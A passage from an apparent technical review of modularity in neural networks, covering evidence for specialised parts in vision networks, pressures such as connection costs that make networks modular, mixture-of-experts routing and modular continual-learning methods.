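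They also tried the method on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained one mask on all ten classes, to remove weights that weren't needed for any class, and then ten more masks, each with one class left out. Accuracy dropped sharply on the class left out but barely dropped on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often appear against the same blue background.

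This is consistent with the finding that clusters are not specific to classes, because a cluster is a group of whole neurons, while a mask can pick individual weights from anywhere in the network. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires, since the same neuron can carry signals for two functions that use different weights.

The main risk of a false positive comes from training the mask, which is itself a form of learning. If the training images include no aeroplanes, harming aeroplane recognition doesn't increase the error, and removing weights that make other things look like aeroplanes can reduce it. The experiment therefore shows that the network can recognise the nine remaining classes without certain weights, but not that the original network had a part for recognising aeroplanes.

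### Faces and objects in one network

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained a single VGG-16 network both to recognise faces and to categorise objects. The network largely separated the two tasks, although nothing in its design required this. It developed a distinct set of filters for faces, and disabling them mainly impaired face recognition. The team also found varying degrees of segregation for other visual categories, and conjectured that the brain's specialised regions arise for similar reasons.

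This remains some of the best evidence for functional modules in a vision network, because it comes from disabling parts of the network. Many researchers have instead looked for face-selective neurons, which respond more strongly to faces than to other things, but that test gives false positives. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) showed faces and 15 other classes of image to a network with randomly permuted weights, and found face-selective neurons in its last convolutional layer. Those neurons could not have been supporting face recognition, because the network had never learned it.

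Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, later studied the same network as Dobs and colleagues and confirmed that measuring selectivity is a poor substitute for disabling parts of the network. They applied four common measures of face selectivity. One labelled up to 20 per cent of individual units as face-selective, and the other three labelled at most 3 per cent. They then ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by how much disabling them mattered. The best of the four measures had an absolute correlation of only 0.29 with that ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet a separate classifier could identify faces about equally well from the filters chosen by any of the measures. Filters can evidently carry information about faces without being the ones the network relies on most.

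It is less clear why the network separated the two tasks. Faces may need a different kind of processing from other objects. But the two tasks also had different training pictures and output units, and the addition experiment suggests that differences like these may be enough to make a network separate tasks.

### Branches in early image classifiers

Some early image classifiers have layers split into branches, parallel groups of filters that exchange no information until a later layer joins them. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, had two branches in its first layers so that it could train on two graphics processors. After training, the first layer of one branch contained mostly black-and-white edge detectors, and the first layer of the other contained mostly colour detectors. Voss and colleagues (2021) reported in *Branch Specialization* that the same split appears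 when AlexNet is retrained, when other architectures are given branched first layers, and when the training images are photographs of places instead of objects.

InceptionV1, another early classifier, has nine blocks with four branches each. In one layer, all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If detectors were placed at random, the chance of this would be about (32/256)⁹, or 7 in a billion. In the next layer, all 30 features related to curves are in a branch with 96 of 480 neurons, which would have a chance of less than 1 in 10²⁰. These calculations assume the categories were chosen in advance. Researchers devised them after looking at the network, but the probabilities are so low that this hardly matters.

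Filter size is a more serious confound. The specialised branches had filters five pixels wide, while their neighbours' were one or three pixels wide, and wide filters may suit some features better. Voss and colleagues answer that the two layers are adjacent and contain fairly similar features, so if filter size were the whole explanation, the wide branch should have contained the same kinds of feature in both layers.

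They also found signs of the same division in networks without early branches. They analysed the sizes of the weights between the first two layers of one such network and found that the largest difference in how first-layer neurons connect to the second layer was between colour neurons and black-and-white ones. So branches may partly fix in place a structure that training would produce anyway.

Specialisation in InceptionV1's later layers was harder to study because many neurons there respond to several unrelated things. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to separate these mixed responses into features. He found that features for animals in particular poses or positions were concentrated in the branch with the widest filters, often across several layers. In one layer, neurons in that branch made up roughly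 40 to 60 per cent of a typical feature for animal parts, which is a large share for the smallest of four branches but still leaves around half of each feature in the others. Bozoukov gives examples instead of a full count, and he did not disable the branch to see whether the network got worse at recognising animals.

### Three ways to redraw the boundaries

Saha and colleagues, whose 2026 work on subspaces was discussed earlier, look for a map that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. One block of the list should serve function A, another function B, and the remainder everything else. They allow three families of map, each including the one before. The table gives the simplest case of each, extending the earlier two-neuron example in which *a* matters only for one function and *b* only for the other.

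| Activations of the two neurons | Simplest map that separates *a* from *b* | How to recover *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | Permutation: reorder the neurons | Read each neuron directly |
| *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* | Orthogonal: rotate the axes | Take half the sum and half the difference |
| *a* + *b* and *b* | Invertible: also stretch and skew the axes | Subtract the second from the first; read the second directly |

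No rotation can separate the functions in the last row, because the direction that isolates *a* is not at right angles to the one that isolates *b*. (Strictly, a rotation in the middle row gives *a* and *b* multiplied by √2, which makes no difference here.)

To find a map, the team recorded a network's activity during two tasks and trained the map so that a simple readout from block A could produce the answers to task A, and likewise for B. Then came the causal test. At every time step they applied the map, set one block to zero, converted the result back into activations, and let the network continue. They scored the damage on new trials with a double dissociation index:

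index = (smaller of the two intended losses) − (larger of the two collateral losses), or 0 if this is negative

Each network in these tests had 256 units and was recurrent, meaning that its activity at one moment feeds into the next. In one experiment, the input combined noisy movement and colour, and a cue specified which one the network had to report. Intact networks got 87.2 per cent of trials right for both movement and colour.

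| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The average intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the average collateral losses are 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger collateral loss from the smaller intended loss gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The collateral damage is roughly a tenth of the intended damage, which fits the idea of near decomposability fairly well. But removing the remainder lowers accuracy on each task by about 15 points, so both tasks depend on something outside their own subspaces. Only an invertible map produced this separation, while permutations and rotations scored close to zero.

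The comparison mentioned earlier, between responding opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger, gave a different pattern. The result depended on the function each unit applies to its summed input. One type of network used tanh, which levels off at both ends, and the other used softplus, which is never negative and rises without limit.

| Type of network | Chosen neurons removed | Subspaces removed, after a rotation | Subspaces removed, after an invertible map |
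|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

In the tanh networks, a more thorough search for the best assignment of neurons reached only 0.08. Earlier researchers, who tested only neurons, had called these networks non-modular. In the softplus networks, the invertible map did slightly worse than the rotation, although every rotation is also an invertible map. This can happen because training optimises a substitute for the index and may not find the best map.

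A map this flexible might create a separation that isn't in the network, so the team ran several controls in the motion and colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The shuffled control is more informative because it keeps the whole search and removes only the real tasks, whereas a random map has little chance of finding any separation. The method also found little separation, as it should, between judging two stimuli at once and judging them with a delay between them, which share most of their computation. No map separated these tasks with an index above about 0.05.

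The same experiments show that a direction in a network's activity can predict a variable well even if the network does not depend on that direction to use the information. The team used regression to find the single direction that best tracked the strength of the motion, and did the same for colour. Each direction accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in its variable, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

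### Content and style in vision models

Saha and colleagues also tested large image models, with Swin-Base, a type of transformer, as their main example. They wanted to know whether Swin-Base represents a picture's content, such as objects and layout, separately from its style, such as texture and colours. They repainted 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles, which gave 640,000 training images. They then trained maps to group images with the same content in one subspace and images with the same style in another.

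The team tested this on 100 new photographs, each rendered in 100 new styles. Each of the 10,000 images therefore had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The team retrieved each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio in the next table is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace, divided by that share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the share of neighbours with the same content in the content subspace, divided by that share in the style subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

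| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

When the team shuffled the labels before training, the ratios stayed close to 1 for all three maps. Other transformers and several convolutional networks gave results similar to Swin-Base's. The ResNet family was the main exception. For ResNet-50, even the invertible map reached only about 1.2 on both ratios, so content and style are not separable in every image classifier.

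The subspaces also worked on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The content subspace grouped these by shape and the style subspace by texture, although both did well on texture because the categories were broad. As a negative control, the team tried to separate the content of a picture of a digit from the digit's category. The method failed, as expected, because the content determines the category.

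These image retrieval results show that an outside observer can read content and style from different subspaces, but not that the network uses those subspaces separately. The causal scores of 0.37 and 0.47 come from small recurrent networks doing laboratory tasks. For the vision models, the equivalent experiment would be to remove the content subspace and check whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures. Saha and colleagues call this a natural next step. Their motion and colour directions did not affect behaviour, which is a good reason not to assume the result.

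An invertible map can also stretch some directions more than others, and because retrieval depends on distances, this changes which images count as neighbours. Part of the improvement from 7.2 to 16.1 may come from enlarging useful differences that were faint in the original activity. The shuffled labels rule out stretching alone as the cause of the effect, but they don't show that the rest of the network is sensitive to such faint differences.

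### Separate activity, shared weights

Even a perfect double dissociation between subspaces would not mean that engineers could improve one function without disturbing the other. Disabling a subspace changes only the network's activity, but training changes the weights, and the same weights can produce activity in two entirely separate subspaces.

Convolutional networks share weights across image positions by design. Suppose a filter with a single weight of 2 processes both halves of an image. The left half has an input of 3 and the right half an input of 5, so the activations are 6 and 10. If one task uses only the left half and another only the right, their activations are perfectly separated, and silencing the left activation ruins the first task without affecting the second. Now suppose the first task would work better with an activation of 9. Gradient descent can achieve this by raising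 the weight from 2 to 3, but that also raises the right activation from 10 to 15. The second task then gets a wrong input, even though it doesn't use the left activation.

Recurrent networks also reuse their weights, at each time step rather than at each position. In almost any deep network, early layers supply features to many later functions. Content and style might occupy separate subspaces near the output of Swin-Base while depending on the same edge detectors near the input. A change that improved those detectors for content could make them worse for style.

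A test based on neurons could also miss functions that can be changed separately. On the view that neurons are like wires, two functions could share every neuron in a layer and still use different weights, so an engineer could alter one set of weights without altering the other. But Csordás and colleagues thought that even the separation between weights in their network for addition and multiplication might be too weak to prevent training on one operation from interfering with the other. None of the experiments on subspaces included the direct test, which is to retrain one function and measure the other.

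### Splitting the weights into components

It makes sense to look in a network's weights for parts that engineers can change. Parameter decomposition treats all of the weights as one long list of numbers and tries to write it as a sum of simpler lists, called components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) contrasts this with methods that record activations for a given input, which reveal features but give no standard way to divide the model itself into reusable mechanisms.

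It is easy to find components that add up to a network's weights, because each weight can be split in many ways. A weight of 5 could be 2 + 3 or 9 − 4. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first of these methods, acknowledges that components could sum to the original network and have nothing to do with how it works. The method therefore also requires that each input need as few components as possible, and that each component be simple, involving few layers and few independent patterns of weights.

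During training, the original method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output for a given input. It then runs the network again with only the most important components and adjusts them so that this reduced network gives the same output as the full one. One weakness is that gradients do not always measure importance accurately. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) seeks components with the same properties, but learns a separate function to predict each component's importance. It also builds components from the simplest possible pieces, each of which detects one pattern in a layer's input and adds one pattern to the layer's output.

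A subtler false positive remains when two supposedly unimportant components cancel out. If they contribute +3 and −3 to the same activation, removing both changes nothing, so they look irrelevant, but removing only one shifts the activation by 3. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces a stricter method, adversarial parameter decomposition, which trains for a property that rules this out. The important components should be enough to produce the output, whichever of the others are present. This is close to what an engineer would want from a module, since parts that a function doesn't need can be added or removed without affecting it.

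The newest method deals with language models, and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* left open whether its assumptions hold beyond toy networks. Neither result shows how the weights of a depth estimator or an object detector would divide. The requirement also concerns removing components, while improving a function means changing the components it uses. In the example of the filter that processes both halves of an image, the single weight of 2 belongs to a component that both tasks need. A correct decomposition would show that the tasks share this component, but an engineer who changed it for the left half would still affect the right half.

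## What makes networks become modular

Among networks not designed to be modular, some learn to separate their functions and others do not. Ordinary training scores a network only on its outputs, so a modular network often scores no better than one that mixes its functions together. Researchers have therefore looked for additional pressures that favour modules, first in simulated evolution and later in gradient descent.

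### Two networks with the same score

Suppose a network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has to reproduce each at its own output. It could carry *a* through one hidden neuron and *b* through another. It could also mix them as in the earlier two-neuron example, with activations of 0.71(*a* + *b*) and 0.71(*a* − *b*), and then undo the mixing in the output layer. (The 0.71 is 1/√2, which makes the two steps cancel exactly.) Both networks give the same outputs for every input, so they have the same error, and gradient descent on that error will not turn one into the other.

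| Hidden neurons | Connections | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: *a* and *b* | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed: 0.71(*a* + *b*) and 0.71(*a* − *b*) | 8 | 4 | 5.7 |

A penalty on the weights could break the tie, but the sum of squared weights, which engineers often add to the error to keep weights small, is 4 for both versions. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) argues more generally that rotating a layer's activity leaves the squared penalty unchanged, so mixing doesn't increase it. The paper conjectures that this penalty will not do much to produce modules in any network. A penalty on the number of connections or on their absolute size does favour the separate version.

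Exact ties like this one depend on linear neurons, but good modular and non-modular solutions also coexist in more realistic networks. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and wiring cost on a small pattern-recognition task. They found networks with perfect scores throughout the range, including many non-modular ones with long wiring.

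### Goals that change

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, looked for the missing pressure toward modularity in simulated evolution, where a program repeatedly scores a population of networks on a task and copies the better ones with random mutations over many generations. In one task, the networks viewed an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, where certain patterns on each side counted as an object. One goal required the network to answer yes only when both sides contained an object, while the other required a yes when either side did.

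Kashtan and Alon switched the goal every 20 generations. They called such goals modularly varying because each one combines the same subproblems (is there an object on the left, and is there one on the right?) in a different way. They measured modularity with a version of Q, the score that Béna and Goodman used, rescaled so that a comparable random network would get 0 and the most modular possible network 1. The population evolved modular networks when the goal switched and non-modular ones when it was fixed, and the non-modular networks were slower to adapt to a new goal. Their logic circuits even reached a given level of performance sooner with switching goals than with a fixed one.

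Separate detectors for left and right can let a network switch goals by changing one number. Suppose one neuron outputs +1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if not, and another does the same for the right. A final neuron adds the two outputs and a constant, and outputs yes if the total is zero or more. With a constant of −1, it detects objects on both sides, because two objects give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, a yes, while one object gives −1, a no. If a mutation changes the constant to 0, it detects an object on either side, because one object now gives 0, a yes, while no objects give −2, a no. A network that mixes left and right pixels from the start may need many coordinated changes to make the same switch, so its descendants adapt more slowly each time the goal changes.

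This explanation only works if goals change but keep sharing subproblems, because otherwise a population has nothing lasting to build modules around. Some field evidence supports it, since bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks. But Clune and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change modularly or whether they change fast enough.

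Other simulations have failed to produce modules from alternating goals. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a model of hosts and parasites in which the target for a network of genes kept alternating. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the target alternated. An earlier model by Espinosa-Soto and Wagner had produced modules from two partly overlapping targets, but it differed in several ways, such as presenting the targets simultaneously instead of in turn.

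The kind of mutation matters too. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that the usual rule, which adds a random number to a connection's strength, rarely leads to modules. Multiplying the strength by a random number works much better when the task divides into parts. One likely reason is that multiplication leaves weak connections weak. Doubling a strength of 0.01 gives 0.02, while adding 0.5 gives 0.51. Like the usual mutation rule, gradient descent adds to weights rather than multiplying them. Kashtan and Alon's result is therefore good evidence that changing goals can produce modules, but not that they usually do. Most perception networks are also trained towards one fixed goal, the condition under which the retina networks did not become modular.

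### A price on connections

Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed and penalised networks for their connections instead. In animals, longer nerve fibres take more resources to grow, use more energy and delay signals more. They hypothesised that selection for fewer, shorter connections produces modules as a by-product, whether or not the modules are useful at the time.

Clune and colleagues used the same kind of eight-pixel retina and the goal of finding an object on both sides. Each network had three hidden layers of up to 8, 4 and 2 neurons and one output neuron, and each connection had a strength of −2, −1, 1 or 2. The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the hidden neurons placed to minimize this sum. Selection took the cost into account only a quarter of the time, because survival presumably depends more on performance than on wiring. The researchers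 evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, 50 times with the cost and 50 times without it. They then switched networks with perfect scores to the other goal. The table gives medians.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on all 256 patterns | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
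| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The improvement in performance is surprising because a second objective could interfere with the first. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to tune. Penalizing connections also moves the population away from tangled, densely connected designs, where many of the other runs got stuck just short of a perfect score.

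Several controls support the role of connection costs. Replacing the cost with a random number as the second objective did not produce the effect, so having two objectives is not enough. Mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce it either. The effect persisted when the cost counted connections instead of measuring their length, and when the pixel positions were scrambled so that the left and right pixels were no longer separated. Combining connection costs with changing goals gave more modularity than either pressure alone. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports that connection costs also arranged modules into a hierarchy, which improved adaptation even after controlling for modularity.

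The faster adaptation is direct evidence for evolvability, the capacity of a population to produce useful heritable variation, and it supports Marr's claim that modular systems are easier to improve. But the new goal suited a network that was already divided into left and right, because it reused both subproblems and changed only how to combine them. A new goal that depended on comparing pixels across the two sides might have favoured the non-modular networks.

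There are two good reasons to doubt that connection costs explain most of the modularity in biology. If these costs were a tight constraint, connections should use a large share of an organism's resources. That is plausible for the human brain but not for a bacterium, which needs few copies of each signalling molecule and so uses little of its resources to make them. The mechanism also seems to work only within a narrow range of costs, because a very small cost has no effect and a very large one removes useful connections. Modules exist in practically every known organism, and at many scales within each, which suggests a more robust cause.

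The simulations partly address the second objection. Clune and colleagues still got modular, high-performing networks when selection always took connection cost into account. However, their algorithm keeps many different compromises between performance and cost instead of adding the two into one score, which makes a workable balance easier to find. They have no comparable answer to the first objection, and they say the costs of connections inside cells need further study.

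### Penalties during training

Engineers can impose a price on connections whether or not nature does. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position in space and trained networks by gradient descent on

loss = prediction error + λ × (sum over all connections of length × |weight|)

with a similar small charge for each neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its input. The number λ sets how much wiring matters relative to accuracy. A connection's length is the gap between layers plus the sideways distance between its two neurons. If the layers are 0.5 apart, a weight of 0.5 between neurons directly in line adds 0.25 to the sum. The same weight between neurons 2 units apart sideways adds 1.25, or five times as much.

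Gradient descent can weaken a long connection but cannot move a neuron, so two neurons that work together may remain at opposite ends of their layers. The training procedure therefore periodically tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer, together with all their connections, and keeps a swap if it shortens the wiring. A swap leaves the network's output unchanged, just as renumbering the neurons would.

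On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, which means a third more errors. Liu and colleagues tested only small networks and left open whether the method works at larger scale.

Later work supports the importance of distance. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), networks with a distance-based penalty became steadily more modular as the penalty increased, while modularity in the other networks peaked at a weaker setting. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that, in networks that learn by trial and error, distance weighting and moving neurons both made the modules more isolated. Distance weighting was particularly important for making groups in the wiring match groups in the activity. Certain kinds of noise that depend on a neuron's activity also promote modular wiring, according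 to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They act like a penalty on the products of weights and activations, and engineers can apply that penalty directly to avoid the slower learning that the noise causes.

A more direct approach is to penalise connections between groups. Filan and colleagues had already trained small networks to be more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, assigned the neurons of a layer to groups before training and used

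C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

loss = prediction error − λC

so that training rewards the network for keeping its weights inside the groups. In the earlier example of four parts in two pairs, C is 0.999 with links of 0.01 between the pairs and 0.58 with links of 0.3. Golechha and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had a C of about 0.6 when they split it into two groups, and chance would give 0.5. By this measure the network was about as entangled as the second version of the example.

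Training with the penalty made the groups almost independent, with no reported drop in overall performance on the image tasks. A version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions did get worse.

### Whether people would recognise the modules

An auditor needs the groups in a network to be sparsely connected to each other and to do jobs that the auditor can name and test. The retina task is a favourable case because its designers know the right division in advance. With a connection cost, the most modular division of the network put the left and right pixels in different groups in 56 per cent of runs, compared with none without the cost. In 39 per cent of runs, Clune and colleagues found a pair of neurons that gave perfect answers to the two subproblems. So even on a task built from two halves, the connection cost often failed to produce parts that matched them.

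The same pressure also increased modularity on a task with no natural parts, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. Modularity was lower than on the divisible task, but clearly higher than without the pressure. An auditor who found groups in that network could waste a lot of time looking for the subproblem each one solves.

Liu and colleagues had their clearest success with formulas. When one output depended only on two of four inputs and the other on the remaining two, the network split into two unconnected halves. A network for modular addition, in which sums wrap around at 59 as hours do at 12, developed three visibly separate modules, but each appeared to contribute a vote on the same answer rather than carry out one step of a calculation. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Randomly changing the starting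 weights by around one part in a million left the modules in roughly the same places but substantially altered the wiring between the second layer and the output.

The digit classifier became easier to interpret. It stopped using pixels at the edge of the image that are always blank, and the output neurons for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other, probably because the digits look similar. Most weights in the middle layer were negative and most in the last layer were positive, which suggests that the network identifies a digit partly by which patterns are absent from the image. These findings help explain how the network works, but they don't show separate modules for features such as loops or straight strokes.

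Golechha and colleagues tested each group by switching it off, and then by switching off all the others. In the CIFAR-10 network, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Groups in ordinary networks also specialised in classes, so this specialisation can't be credited to the penalty. In the language models, they found little or no specialisation with or without the penalty, apart from some in GPT-2 for individual pieces of text. They concluded that the modules did not bring the expected gains in interpretability.

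The penalty did have one practical benefit for images. Golechha and colleagues removed the connections a network could do without when recognising a given class, then counted the remaining weights. Networks trained without the penalty needed 61 per cent more weights per class, on average, than those trained with it. The penalty applied to only 1,024 of about 271,000 weights, so it must have changed the network's organisation beyond those weights. An auditor would have fewer weights to examine for each class but would still have to work out what they do.

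### Experts that divide the images between them

In a mixture-of-experts network, designers build in the parts, and training determines what each one does. A small gating network, or router, sends each input to a few of several subnetworks, called experts. Training usually includes a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise the router may send every input to one expert. Anyone can record which experts an image reaches, which could help with auditing if the experts divided the task in an interpretable way. But Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021), in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, found that existing designs and training methods did not reliably produce such a division, even on simple image tasks.

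Human categories may not be the best way to divide inputs for a task. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained a network to compress and redraw sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. In one version, the category labels determined which of five experts redrew each sketch. In the other, the router learned which expert to use. This self-organised version did best with about seven experts, with an error of about 15.7, against 16.6 for the labelled version. Part of that gain could come from having two more experts. Its divisions matched the labels fairly closely (a correlation of 0.802), but some experts handled part of a category or sketches from several categories. This makes sense for redrawing, because a sketch of only a cat's face has more in common with a human face than with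 a sketch of a whole cat.

Even when the router appears to sort images into familiar categories, the experts may respond to something else. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts on unlabelled photographs to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. The routers mostly separated living things from objects, and this division recurred in networks trained from different starting weights. One expert looked like a deer detector on a standard set of test images, but a much more varied collection showed that it responded more strongly to grainy images, and the deer photographs happened to be grainy.

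They then compared the experts with 66 dimensions that other researchers had derived from about 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. The dimensions include "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The next table shows the dimension most closely associated with each expert in a four-expert network, and how much of the variation all 66 dimensions together could predict.

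| Expert | Images the router favours | Variation predicted | Images the expert responds to most | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | House or furnishing | 48% | Electronics or technology | 14% |
| 1 | Animal | 53% | Fine-grained pattern | 13% |
| 2 | House or furnishing | 54% | Transport or movement | 20% |
| 3 | Animal | 42% | Animal | 14% |

Human dimensions predict about half of the variation in the router's preferences but at most a fifth of the variation in how strongly the experts respond. An auditor who labelled expert 1 "animals" from the routing would miss its stronger response to fine patterns. However, Tangtartharakul and Storrs measured the responses by sending every image through every expert, so some of the mismatch may involve images that the router would normally send elsewhere.

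*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) gives a more favourable picture for models that process both images and text. The study recorded which experts were active for 100 images from each of 200 classes and compared all 19,900 pairs of classes. Classes with related meanings shared more experts than unrelated ones, including some that do not look alike, and the study attributes this to meaning rather than low-level visual similarity. The evidence is based on which experts were active, though, and the supposed deer detector is a reason to check what experts respond to before naming them. Because related classes share experts, retraining an expert on one animal may also alter how the model recognises related animals.

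## Adding new abilities without damaging old ones

If engineers train a car's perception network only on pictures of a new road sign, it may get worse at recognising cyclists, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on all the old pictures together with the new ones would avoid this, but Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) point out in *PackNet* that engineers may lack the storage space or the legal right to keep the old data. Researchers in continual learning, where tasks or data arrive in sequence, look for ways to add an ability using little or none of the old data. Many of their methods give each new ability its own part of the network.

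### Why new training overwrites old abilities

Call the old task A and the new one B. Each has its own error, or loss, and its own gradient, but a training step on B uses only B's gradient. For a small step of size η, the effect on A is

change in A's loss ≈ −η × (A's gradient · B's gradient)

The dot product in brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. The next table uses a network with two weights and a step size of 0.1.

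| A's gradient | B's gradient | Dot product | Change in A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.2, −1) | −0.3 | +0.03 |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.2, 1) | 0.7 | −0.07 |
| (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the step lowers the first weight by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.1. The first change reduces A's loss by 0.02, but the second increases it by 0.05, so the loss rises by 0.03. In the second row, similar changes help both tasks, so training on B also improves A, which researchers call transfer. In the last row, the tasks depend on different weights, so training on B does not affect A.

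If the network has stopped improving on A, A's gradient is close to zero, so the first steps of training on B do little harm to A. The harm grows as the weights move further from the values that suited A. For a weight with a curvature of 4 (a measure of how sharply the loss bends), moving it by *d* raises A's loss by about ½ × 4 × *d*². A move of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.02, and a move of 1 raises it by about 2.

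*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) showed that a neural network can forget less, without modules, if learning is slowed on the weights that mattered most for old tasks. Many researchers had thought forgetting was inevitable. The method adds a penalty for moving each weight, proportional to the weight's importance and to the square of the distance it moves. But if both tasks depend heavily on the same weight, the penalty can only trade one task against the other. Modular methods aim for the result in the last row of the table instead.

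### A new column or a reserved share of the weights

In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) give each task its own network, called a column. When a new task arrives, they freeze the existing columns and train a new one from random weights. Each layer of the new column receives activations from the older columns through lateral connections, so it can reuse their features. The old columns receive no signals from the new one, so performance on old tasks cannot change.

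This protection did not prevent transfer to new tasks. Rusu and colleagues measured networks' scores on Atari games over the course of training, counting a network trained only on the target game as 100 per cent. Networks that first learned another game and then retrained all their weights on the target game averaged 133 per cent, while progressive networks with four columns averaged 141 per cent. However, a frozen column cannot benefit from anything the network learns later.

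Size is a more serious problem. In the simplest version, ten tasks need ten columns and 45 sets of lateral connections, one for each pair of columns. Rusu and colleagues found that their networks used only a fraction of the added capacity. Someone also has to specify the task so that the network uses the right column. That is easy for a computer game but not for a camera frame that might contain a cyclist, a road sign or both.

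Mallya and Lazebnik avoided most of this growth by reserving weights inside one network. They started with a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, set the smallest 50 or 75 per cent of the weights in each layer to zero, and retrained the rest to recover the lost accuracy. They then froze the retrained weights, which later tasks could use but not change, and trained the zeroed ones on the next task. They repeated this procedure until the network could also recognise species of birds, models of cars and types of flowers.

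The next table gives error rates. In the last column, the whole network stays frozen except for a new output layer.

| Task | Separate network for each task | PackNet, pruning 75% each time | New output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 22.6% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| Cars | 14.0% | 15.8% | 56.4% |
| Flowers | 8.7% | 9.8% | 20.5% |

The extra errors on ImageNet came from the initial pruning, and adding the other tasks did not increase them. The combined network took up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks. But the free weights eventually run out. If each task keeps a quarter of what is left, the first four tasks leave 32 per cent of the weights free, and the tenth task gets less than 2 per cent. The user must also choose a mask, which records the weights a task uses, and PackNet cannot run all its tasks at once.

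### Choosing a part for each image

*Expert Gate* (2016) describes a way to choose an expert automatically. For each task, the system adds a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. An autoencoder trained on birds should reproduce a new picture of a bird more accurately than one trained on cars, so the system sends each image to the expert whose autoencoder makes the smallest error.

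Choosing only the expert whose autoencoder has the lowest error works less well when the errors are close. If two autoencoders have errors of 0.10 and 0.12, the system discards the second expert on very little evidence. *Modular Continual Learning via Zero-Leakage Reconstruction Routing and Autonomous Task Discovery* (2026) warns that such forced choices can cause misclassification, and combines the experts' outputs with weights proportional to exp(−*s* × error). If the sensitivity *s* is 10, the two experts get weights of 55 and 45 per cent. The drawback is that every expert has to process the image.

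Current methods usually begin with a large vision network that has already learned from a broad collection of images, and freeze it. They then insert adapters, small networks alongside its layers that compute

adapter output = W_up × ReLU(W_down × h)

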